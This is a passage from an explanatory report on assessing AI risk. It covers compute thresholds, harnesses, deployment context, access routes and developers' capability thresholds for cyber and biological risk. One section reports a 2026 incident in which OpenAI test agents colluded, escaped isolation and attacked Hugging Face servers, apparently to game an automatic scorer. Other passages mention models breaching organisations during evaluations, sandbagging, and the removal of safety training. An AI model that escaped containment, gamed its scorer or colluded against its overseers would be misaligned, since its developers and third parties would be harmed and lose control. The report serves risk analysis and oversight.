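An assessor who made this mistake would put the model in the most heavily regulated class on both sides of the Atlantic. The same point applies to comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to its developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It is about 50% larger than Mistral Large 4, but the formula gives the same compute for both models on the same number of tokens.

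President Biden's 2023 executive order set 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting to the government. California's frontier AI law of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number, as did the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. S. 3312 sets no compute threshold and does not call for developers to report training compute. It does call for the size of the model and of the data, which are the two inputs to the formula if the developer gives the number of active parameters and measures the data in tokens.

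The result for Mistral Large 4 is less certain than it appears in the table. With 49 billion active parameters, the estimate reaches 10^25 at 34 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large recent model. EU law also counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, but the formula as applied here covers only pretraining.

The hardware provides a second estimate. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, and Franzen reports that this took roughly two months. Each such GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. In 60 days, 3,800 of them could therefore perform at most

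3,800 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.5 × 10^15) ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 operations

Chips never reach their full speed over a whole training run. This run would have passed the EU threshold if the chips averaged a little over 20% of their full speed, whereas the estimate based on 20 trillion tokens implies only 12%. Developers of large dense models often manage more than 20%, but mixture-of-experts models tend to be less efficient, and the two months may include restarts and idle time. The model could therefore be above or below the threshold. news.at found nothing in the company's documents about how the EU's rules classify it. An assessor would do better to ask the developer for its own count of the training compute than to rely on either estimate, and should record which method produced the number.

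### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

Training compute has become a worse proxy for capability. It was a fair one for several years, when developers improved models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more data. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, but Epoch AI estimated that it used less training compute. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to extend the later training of a smaller model than to pretrain a bigger one. OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

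Mistral describes a similar strategy. According to Journal du Net, the company credits its progress to reinforcement learning in hundreds of thousands of automatically generated practice environments, which set problems in mathematics, coding and the search for software flaws. One of its executives claims that its methods match or exceed rivals' capabilities with much less compute. The company has an interest in saying so, and the index scores above don't obviously support the claim. Whether or not it is true, laws can count the operations spent on reinforcement learning, as the EU's does, but an operation spent on practising the search for software flaws may add far more to a model's usefulness in an attack than one spent on reading web pages.

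Computation at the time of use escapes a training threshold entirely. Producing or reading a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter. An attempt of 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for its simulated corporate network, would take a model with 49 billion active parameters about

2 × (49 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) ≈ 10^19 operations

That is about one 600,000th of the estimated training compute, though long texts require somewhat more. In AISI's cyber tests, larger token budgets greatly improved models' results. An attacker can buy the same improvement without further training, and the model's structural record will not change.

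In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", which passes on ability without repeating all the computation used to train the teacher. By the formula, training a student with 18 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. This is around a tenth of the EU threshold, even if the teacher needed a hundred times as much. Mistral says it used distillation much less than its competitors. If so, differences in their training compute partly reflect how much each developer used distillation.

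Compute was never a good guide to how much harm a model could cause by error. A weak model that disconnects a healthy power line might have needed only a thousandth of the compute of a leading model, so it would have fallen below any compute threshold.

### What a compute threshold is still good for

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training ends, and often before it begins, because it has to reserve the chips. The EU's AI Act relies on this, noting in its recitals that training takes considerable planning, so providers can tell in advance whether a model will pass the compute threshold. Capability can't be known this early because testers need at least a partly trained model. By the time they find a dangerous ability, the developer may already have promised customers a release date.

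The number is also hard to fake. A model can underperform in a test, and a tester can choose poor prompts, but neither affects how many operations the training took. An auditor can check a developer's figure against its chip purchases and electricity use. Mistral's cluster, for example, draws about 10 megawatts.

These advantages make a compute threshold suitable as a first filter. Elicitation by skilled testers is expensive, and it would be wasteful to require it for every model that a university department trains. A threshold can identify which models to test, and the final judgement can then rest on the test results. The EU uses its threshold in roughly this way, since a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

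Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error for a filter than flagging a harmless one. The developer of a large but harmless model that exceeds the threshold has to run some unnecessary tests, but a small, dangerous model that falls below it may reach the public unexamined. A regulator therefore needs other ways to catch the models that the filter misses. It could require tests of any model distilled from one that exceeded the threshold, or of any that scores above a set level on public benchmarks. It could also set lower thresholds for models trained on more dangerous data, as Biden's order did for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The reporting threshold for these models was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure.

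On this evidence, assessors should record compute and act on it early, but should not use it as the basis for any claim about what a model can or cannot do.

### The components around the model

Under the bill's third sub-item and NIST's Map 4, an organisation maps the risks and benefits of every component. The table lists these for a version of the control-room assistant that can prepare a switching order for an engineer to approve, along with a possible control for each component.

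| Component | Benefit | Risk | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model (third party) | Diagnoses alarms and drafts switching steps | Gives wrong answers with confidence | Fix the version; retest before any update |
| Harness | Lets the assistant work through a fault in many steps | Drops an early reading when it shortens a long history | Test long incidents as well as short ones |
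| Memory | Carries facts from one shift to the next | Keeps a false fact long after its source has gone | Have engineers review entries; give them expiry dates |
| Manual search | Supplies local knowledge | Returns instructions for equipment that no longer exists | Date every document; withdraw old ones |
| Alarm feed, including a weather service (third party) | Shows the present state of the grid | Passes on faulty or forged readings | Compare with a second source |
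| Filter on proposals | Blocks forbidden switching steps | Misses a dangerous step, or blocks a necessary one | Measure both error rates |
| Link to the switching software | Saves typing during an emergency | Turns a wrong sentence into a power cut | Require an engineer's approval |

Recording each component's benefits keeps the company from removing one without realizing what it was for. Switching off the memory would eliminate its risks, but the night shift would have to explain a half-finished repair to the assistant again.

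Some entries in the table affect the upper limit of what the system can do, and others affect how reliably it does it. The harness and the link to the switching software raise the limit because they let the assistant pursue a plan and act on the grid. The manuals and the alarm feed mainly affect reliability. A filter can lower the limit, but only for someone using the assistant as the company set it up.

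The table treats each component separately, but many failures pass through several. Suppose a contractor's manual contains a wrong switching sequence. The search retrieves it, and the assistant follows it and saves it to memory as an established procedure. The filter lets the sequence through because it checks each step separately and each is permitted. A week later the contractor corrects the manual, but the memory still holds the old version. The owner of each component could truthfully report that it had worked as designed. NIST observes that people in charge of one part of a system often cannot see or control the others. An assessor can address this by tracing a few realistic errors through the whole system and adding to the table whatever lets them through.

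The mapping also has to continue after launch. NIST calls for organisations to monitor both the components and the whole system in use, and to plan for the failure of any high-risk third-party data or AI system. The power company would need to decide in advance what its engineers will do if the weather service sends no data during a storm, or if a model it rents becomes unavailable. Mistral, which promotes models that customers run themselves, argues that losing access to a tool during a cyber incident can itself become a serious security risk. Running the model in-house would remove that risk, but the company would then have to maintain the hardware and the safeguards.

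### One model, two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach that goal. Buntz (2026) reported the same day, in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

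The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its previous work.

The Provider Adapter run scored higher than the Standard run and cost less. The Standard run cost about $26,000 at the model's maximum reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter run cost $18,817 at a lower setting, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the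 adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

But TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar change for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when OpenAI's harness retained its reasoning and condensed its history. In one game, Sol solved all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, and tripling that would give only about 23%. Astra scored far higher with a similar harness, so its 99.9% also depended on the model.

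Many news reports nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own did too. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. A developer's charts can also compare results from different setups. Mistral compared its model's 62% on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, with 57% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Franzen traces a 57% result for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a run by Artificial Analysis with Codex, an OpenAI harness. The setup could easily account for part of the five-point gap.

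A capability figure therefore describes a model and a harness together, and the assessor should choose the harness to suit the question. To compare two models, the assessor should run both on the same harness. To estimate maximum capability for misuse, testers should use the best harness they can find or build, since an attacker can do the same. An assessor who recorded only Astra's 62.7% would have understated what a determined user could get from it.

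For reliable performance, only the harness used in the control room matters, and every update to it needs new tests. If the vendor changed the assistant to keep its reasoning from one alarm to the next, the assistant might diagnose a spreading fault much better, but it might also carry a mistake about the first alarm into the next twenty. The company would test for both effects by replaying whole nights of alarms in order, because testing each alarm separately would miss them.

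## Context: who can use the system, for what, and with what access

An assessor's record of context covers who uses the system, for what purpose, and with what access, permissions and oversight. Two power companies could install the same assistant, with the same model, harness and tools, and still face very different risks if one has it advise a trained engineer on the day shift and the other lets a contractor run it overnight unsupervised.

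### The facts to record

Piorkowski and colleagues define context by asking who interacts with the model, who will use its output, and what that output will become part of. A system that could cause severe harm needs a longer list. The table lists seven facts, several from NIST's framework, with invented entries for the control room.

| Fact | Question it answers | Control-room entry |
|---|---|---|
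| Intended and foreseeable uses | What will people do with the system, including things nobody planned? | Diagnoses alarms and drafts switching orders; staff may also turn to it during a cyberattack |
| Users and affected people | Who gives it instructions, and who suffers from a mistake? | 40 trained engineers; 600,000 households |
| Access route | How do people reach the model, and who can cut them off? | Through the vendor's servers; the vendor can close the account |
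| Permissions and connected systems | What can the system read, change or set off? | Reads alarms and manuals; prepares orders but cannot send them |
| Number of users or running copies | How often could an error or misuse occur, and can copies affect one another? | Two copies, one per desk, with a shared memory |
| Human oversight | Who checks the output, how quickly, and with what power to stop it? | One engineer approves each order, in about three minutes |
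| Failure | What happens if the system stops or goes wrong? | Engineers return to printed procedures within five minutes |

Users and affected people need separate entries because they are often different people. An engineer who gets a bad proposal from the assistant can complain to the vendor, but a household that loses power may never learn that the power company uses an assistant. The entry on permissions should include every account and password the system can use, as well as the tools its designers intended it to use.

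The entry on oversight should include how many orders an engineer can check per hour and how many may arrive at peak times. An engineer who takes three minutes to check an order can check 20 an hour. If a storm produces 60 orders an hour, the engineer has to approve most of them unread or let them queue. An entry that lists only "engineer approval" would therefore be inaccurate during the storm.

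The failure entry should cover both an assistant that stops and one that keeps running but gives wrong answers, because engineers will probably take longer to notice the wrong answers. NIST includes response times for failures in its safety metrics, so the company should record how long it takes to notice a fault and how long it then takes to switch to the printed procedures.

### Maintenance notes and water valves

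Suppose a water utility uses the same language model to turn technicians' dictation into maintenance notes and to open and close valves across the water network.

| Fact | Drafting notes | Operating valves |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep a tidy record of repairs | Keep pressure and reservoir levels within limits |
| What receives the output | A folder that planners read | Valve motors |
| Affected people | Mostly staff | Everyone on the network, including hospitals and fire crews |
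| Permissions | Can write to one folder | Can send commands to valves |
| Time to catch an error | Days | Seconds or minutes |
| If the system stops | Technicians type their own notes | Operators have to control the valves by hand |
| Tests needed | Accuracy of the notes | Correct commands in all conditions, including when a sensor fails |

The model itself stays the same, including its architecture, size, training data, knowledge cutoff and tendency to make false statements. The utility can therefore reuse the developer's findings about the model but, as Piorkowski and colleagues point out, has to identify the risks of each new use and context.

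This example uses invented numbers to show how much the context matters. The model gets 1% of its outputs wrong in both jobs. It drafts 200 notes a week, so two are wrong. A supervisor catches nine errors in ten, so one bad note gets through about every five weeks. The valve system sends 500 commands a day, so five are wrong, and each wrong command can burst a pipe. If fixed pressure limits block four of the five, one still reaches the network every day, which is 35 times as often as a bad note gets through.

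In practice the two error rates would differ, since writing a note and choosing a valve setting are different tasks. The utility could not assume that the 1% rate for one task applied to the other without testing it.

The note-taking system can also become more dangerous without any change to the model. If the utility lets its scheduling software read the notes and issue work orders automatically, a note that names the wrong valve could send a crew to shut that valve. The assessor therefore has to ask where the output goes next. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, recommends that developers revisit its guidelines after a significant update, such as connecting a model to live databases.

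### Five access routes

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study by the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), examines how risk changes as developers give people more access to their models. It sets out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and rates six kinds of risk at each. The ratings draw on interviews, a survey and the judgement of a working group, so they are an expert ordering, not measured probabilities. The table matches five common access routes to these levels where possible. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

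| Route | Closest IST level | IST rating for malicious use | Safeguards that remain | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 0: fully closed | Low | Those the developer leaves on, which may be few during testing | Yes, by stopping every copy |
| Limited partners | None | None | Contracts, named accounts and logs; sometimes filters | Yes, if it knows which accounts to close |
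| Public interface | 2: query API | Low to medium | Filters, rate limits, logs and trained refusals | Yes, except for output that users have kept |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | None | None | Filters and logs; refusals may weaken | Yes, by deleting the tuned version |
| Released weights | 4 to 6: downloadable to fully open | Medium-high to high | Licence terms and refusals, which a user can ignore or remove | No |

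**Internal use.** Brammer rates the risk of malicious use of a closed model as low because outsiders would need great resources and expertise to build something similar. This is reasonable for outsiders, provided nobody steals the weights, but it does not apply to what the model might do by itself inside the company.

**Limited partners** include outside evaluators, who often need a version with fewer safeguards. The developer can name each user and close each account. But RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, found that the arrangements for giving evaluators access to leading models are inconsistent. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, there is no common framework for granting or revoking access and no standard way to manage credentials. A developer's claim that it can revoke access may therefore be untrue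 if an evaluator has shared a password that the developer has lost track of.

**Public interface.** The developer can filter requests, limit how many a user sends, keep logs and withdraw the model if it discovers a new danger. Users can sometimes get round the filters with clever wording, so Brammer puts the risk slightly higher than for a closed model. Withdrawing the model does not recover attack code that somebody has already saved, or stop a rival from training a smaller model on answers it has collected.

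With hosted fine-tuning, a customer changes the model's behaviour through extra training while the weights stay on the developer's servers. IST's scale has no level for this. Its level 3, which it rates as medium risk for malicious use, gives researchers more information about the model but doesn't let them fine-tune it. An assessor should treat hosted fine-tuning as riskier than ordinary use of the same interface, because it can weaken the model's refusals and make preventing misuse depend more on the filters.

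Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can run their own copies without the developer's filters and logs. That leaves only the behaviour the model learned in training, which is easy to change. Brammer cites researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200. Some developers require people to apply before downloading, which helps to identify who has a copy, but the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online a week after the company began taking applications in 2023. Partnership on AI notes that a developer cannot shut down the systems that others build on released weights.

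Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can gain a lot by taking the reversible steps first. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months in 2019, from a version with 124 million parameters to one with 1.5 billion. Researchers could study each version before the next came out. A developer today could offer a model through an interface for some months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to release the weights.

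More openness does not raise every risk. Brammer rates the risk that a model reinforces bias highest for the public API, because it can have millions of users, and only medium for fully open models, which outsiders can inspect. The same reasoning applies to harm from errors, since a flawed model behind a popular interface could mislead far more people than one that a few hundred specialists download.

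### The case for open weights

For some deployers, a downloaded model is the safer choice. The water utility could run one on its own machines without an internet connection, which would keep its network plans on site. It could also keep the same version for years, whereas a vendor's update to a hosted model can suddenly make the utility's test results out of date. If the utility's server is secure, nobody can change its copy of the model without its knowledge.

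Access to the weights also benefits outside researchers, who can repeat one another's experiments and look for faults that the developer missed or did not mention. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, lists developers' reasons for openness, including scientific reproducibility, product reliability, data security and economic diversification.

Ukraine's government chose Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, as the basis for a national language model because it wanted control over its own technology, according to a Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report. The contributor argues that a country needs to own the layer in which it adapts the model, and cannot do so if it rents a "black box". Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) gives lower costs and growing adoption as further arguments for openness. The organisation promotes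 open source, but it concedes that putting a project on a public platform does not make it meaningfully open.

Brammer replies that developers can achieve many of these benefits with controlled access, and that most of the benefits take time and money to realise, while a single person can misuse a model quickly. The first point is persuasive for research, since a developer can give scientists deep access without publishing anything. But controlled access does not help Ukraine or the water utility, which want the weights so that nobody else can alter the model or take it away.

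How much danger a new release adds also depends on what is already available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a repeated pattern in which closed models move ahead and open-weight models soon nearly catch up. The assessor should record exactly what the developer released (weights, code, data), under what licence and on what date. The term "open source" is too vague for this. Price (2025), in *AI Openness*, reports that an OECD white paper makes the same complaint about the term, which comes from software.

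### Context before public release

Under the 2023 bill, the first assessment was due 30 days before a system became publicly available. By then, a leading model may have been in use inside the company for months. During training, it attempts tasks with real software tools. Testers then try to elicit its most dangerous abilities, and employees may already use it to write code. An assessor can describe each of these activities as a context, because each has users, permissions, connected systems and some form of oversight.

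The test environment deserves particular care because testers measure maximum capability by switching off safeguards and telling the model to attack. They may run thousands of copies at once. Safety then depends mostly on isolating the copies so that they cannot reach anything outside the test.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, isolation failed while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents break into software. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

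Two accounts appeared on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers how the agents acted and reasoned. OpenAI published its own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report. The table compares the isolation OpenAI intended with what happened.

| What the set-up was meant to ensure | What happened |
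|---|---|
| Agents work separately | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents cannot reach the public internet | Agents reached it in late May and again from 8 July |
| Attacks stay inside the test | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents ran code on 41 of its production servers |
| Monitoring reveals suspicious activity | The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended |

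METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group. A test of a single agent would not have shown this, so an assessor should record how many copies run at once and what they share, even if the designers meant them to be separate.

The tasks were also part of the context. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task honestly kept looking for another way. OpenAI describes them as searching for solutions to copy, whereas METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In both accounts, no human told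 them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI had evidence weeks earlier that the isolation was unreliable. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled the repair did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several signs. The June alert is the most useful detail for an assessor because the monitoring worked, but the staff who received the warning let the test continue.

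OpenAI's technical report also measures how context affects behaviour. After the incident, the company built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran in ChatGPT's production harness with its usual standing instructions. This is good evidence that results from a bare test environment do not carry over to the public product, or vice versa. However, the figure is OpenAI's own, and the rate may not always fall that far. Running many copies could also cancel much of the gain. If the rate fell from a hypothetical 5% to 0.05%, 20,000 agents would still produce ten cases.

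METR's findings have limits. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. To analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account, and METR did not check the company's separate report. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are approximate, but nothing suggests they are wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

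The incident also makes one of IST's ratings out of date. In 2023, Brammer's working group rated fully closed models as low risk for acting without human oversight, and acknowledged that no known study had identified such an outcome. The OpenAI research model in this incident was fully closed. An assessor using the IST scale now should keep the low rating for malicious use by outsiders but judge harmful autonomous action separately, based on the model's abilities and its permissions inside the company. Anthropic has had this problem too. In July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported.

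### Checking the description

Each line of a context description is a claim about how people and machines behave, and the assessor needs to know who checked it and how. Before the incident, a description of OpenAI's test environment might have stated that the agents were isolated. Its writers would have believed this, and the design documents would have supported it. The table lists suggested checks for the control room and the water utility.

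| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| "The assistant has no internet access" | Have security testers try to get out, using every account the assistant holds; compare the network logs with the list of permitted connections |
| "Copies run separately" | Put a harmless marker in one copy's workspace and see whether another copy can find it |
| "Only trained engineers use it" | Compare login records with the training register |
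| "Staff use it only for notes" | Read a random sample of requests |
| "An engineer checks every order" | Plant wrong orders in a simulator and count how many the engineers stop |
| "We can revoke access" | Close a test account and try to use it |
| "Staff respond to alerts" | Trigger a false alert at night and time the response |
| "Operators can take over by hand" | Hold a drill without warning, during a busy shift |

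Engineers who stop all of 20 planted orders could still be missing up to 14% of wrong ones, so a clean record over a few trials proves little here too. The planted orders should also arrive as fast as real ones would on a bad night, because an engineer who catches every mistake in a quiet training room may approve one in a storm. NIST likewise calls for tests in conditions similar to those of deployment.

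The people who built a system are poorly placed to do all the checking, because they share the assumptions behind it. NIST recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not its front-line developers. These reviewers need to see how the system runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR listed what outside investigators should find out about such cases. The list includes which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and whether copies of a model colluded. A developer that records the models, conditions and active safeguards before each large test could answer many of these questions, and might notice beforehand that it cannot be sure whether the copies are separate.

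One successful check is not enough, because OpenAI's technical report warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a vulnerability. The report recommends having AI agents attack a company's own defences continuously. The water utility may not be able to afford this, but it could repeat the relevant checks whenever someone adds a tool, an account or a connection. The report also advises against treating any single control as fully robust, so the utility could fit its valves with mechanical limits that work even if the model, the filter and the operator all fail.

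## From description to a judgement of critical impact

After describing a system, an assessor has to judge whether it could cause severe harm and what the developer or deployer should do about that. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, under which a test result by itself triggers safeguards. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use risk models, in which they estimate each step between a cause and the damage. A threshold gives a quicker answer, but a risk model also accounts for how many people might misuse the system and how much damage each successful misuse would do.

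### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards or review. The developer publishes the threshold, tests each new model against it, and adds the safeguards if the model reaches it. OpenAI has done this since December 2023 under its Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "Critical", a level above "High", if it meets either of these conditions:

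- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them (zero-day exploits);
- given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

Neither condition includes the number of users, their access or the likely damage. This lets the developer decide before it knows who will use the model. It also means that the threshold depends on an unwritten risk model, since somebody at OpenAI must have judged that a model with these abilities could do severe harm.

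A developer also needs a rule for doubtful results. It can wait until tests prove the ability, or act as soon as it cannot rule the ability out. The second option is more cautious and produces more false alarms, but it suits a test in which ten failures in ten attempts still leave a success rate of 26% possible.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the cautious rule first. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. The document cites internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion, but gives no scores. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.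 On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had never placed a model at that level before.

| Evidence OpenAI cites | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| A perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws | They could repeat the test if OpenAI gave them the same restricted access to the model |
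| Better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | The flaws are public, but the test is internal |
| Two unknown flaws that Astra found and used during that test | The software's maintainers could confirm them, since OpenAI was reporting the flaws to them |
| Expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system | Very little, because OpenAI names neither the products nor the experts |

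OpenAI built the V8 test because it suspected that answers to ExploitBench had leaked into the training data. The two previously unknown flaws are stronger evidence than either score, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. But the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published evidence covers only a few products, so OpenAI had to use judgement to conclude that the model met it. If that conclusion was wrong, OpenAI imposed safeguards on a model that didn't need them, which is less dangerous than the opposite mistake.

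OpenAI's second, more important finding was that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It began releasing the model two days later. In tests with prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made five attempts would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once.

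OpenAI also uses automatic filters and watches for abusive accounts, so the real figure could be much lower. The announcement gives no estimate of how often an attacker would get past all the layers.

OpenAI addresses the risk that Astra might attack something by itself by citing a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Astra made no such attempt in the test. OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempts at 56%, but its launch announcement gave 48% for what appears to be the same test, so an outsider would need to know what changed. OpenAI also warns, in a 9 September entry in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

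In August, OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. The 1 September announcement reports no results from them.

OpenAI continued to develop the ability after the Critical finding. It initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. On 5 November, it introduced a specialised model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes.

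### Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two levels for this danger. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1, with the same protections, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. The word "treats" suggests that Anthropic is applying the cautious rule, because a developer can treat a model as dangerous without proving that it is.

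Anthropic describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. It reasoned similarly about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, in that model's *System Card* (2026). Such comparisons save a lot of testing, but a model of equal general ability can still be better at one dangerous task. The comparisons also make the result for a new model depend on how thoroughly Anthropic tested the stronger one.

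The closest decision was on Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed together with Fable 5. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to a copy of its assessment in *Claude Fable 5*. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

MCNAIR, an outside group, has examined the public evidence for the next version, Mythos 5.1. Its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic used both human-run and automated tests to find out whether the model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR points out that this conclusion depends heavily on the human-run tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic had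 introduced in May 2026 with Opus 4.8. A reader can check the definitions and the age of the tests, but an outside group could repeat the human-run tests only with its own specialists and a version of the model without safeguards.

### Developers as judges of their own models

Both companies write their own thresholds, run their own tests and decide whether their own safeguards are good enough. Each decision affects how soon the company can sell the model, so critics have reason to worry that a developer will move a threshold when a model gets close to it.

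Both companies have changed their rules at such times. Anthropic's CB-2 level used to cover help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. To reach the level under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new level looks harder to reach, because a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. The change came shortly before the close decision on Mythos 5. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as Astra approached the Critical level. That rewrite might not weaken the framework, since the company was also adding monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20%.

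*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) criticises developers' safety policies more broadly. It argues that the policies sort complex dangers into a few coarse categories, leave thresholds open to loose interpretation, treat further scaling as the default, and rely on internal evaluation with too little outside oversight.

Developers can reply that they see a model's abilities first, and that a published threshold gives outsiders a standard to hold them to. They have also accepted delays. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirms that it held back the later GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But according to the same post, the people who may review OpenAI's decisions are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

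These replies are a good defence of using thresholds as early warnings, but not of making the developer the sole judge. A developer could answer much of the criticism by settling the wording of its thresholds before it tests a model. If it later changed the wording, it could report the result under both versions. It could also let outside reviewers see the evidence for its safeguards.

### A method for estimating risk step by step

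Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor core. Wisakanto and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted it for AI in a spreadsheet that was still in early user testing when they described it. The assessor works through five steps:

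1. **Choose an aspect of the system.** The options are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (such as tools and access), and the parts of society or nature that it could affect.
2. **Look for ways it could lead to harm.** The assessor supposes that this aspect reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. For the control-room assistant, that could mean giving the present model unlimited internet access.
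3. **Write out the chain of events.** The assessor can work forward from the aspect or backward from a disaster, such as a city without power.
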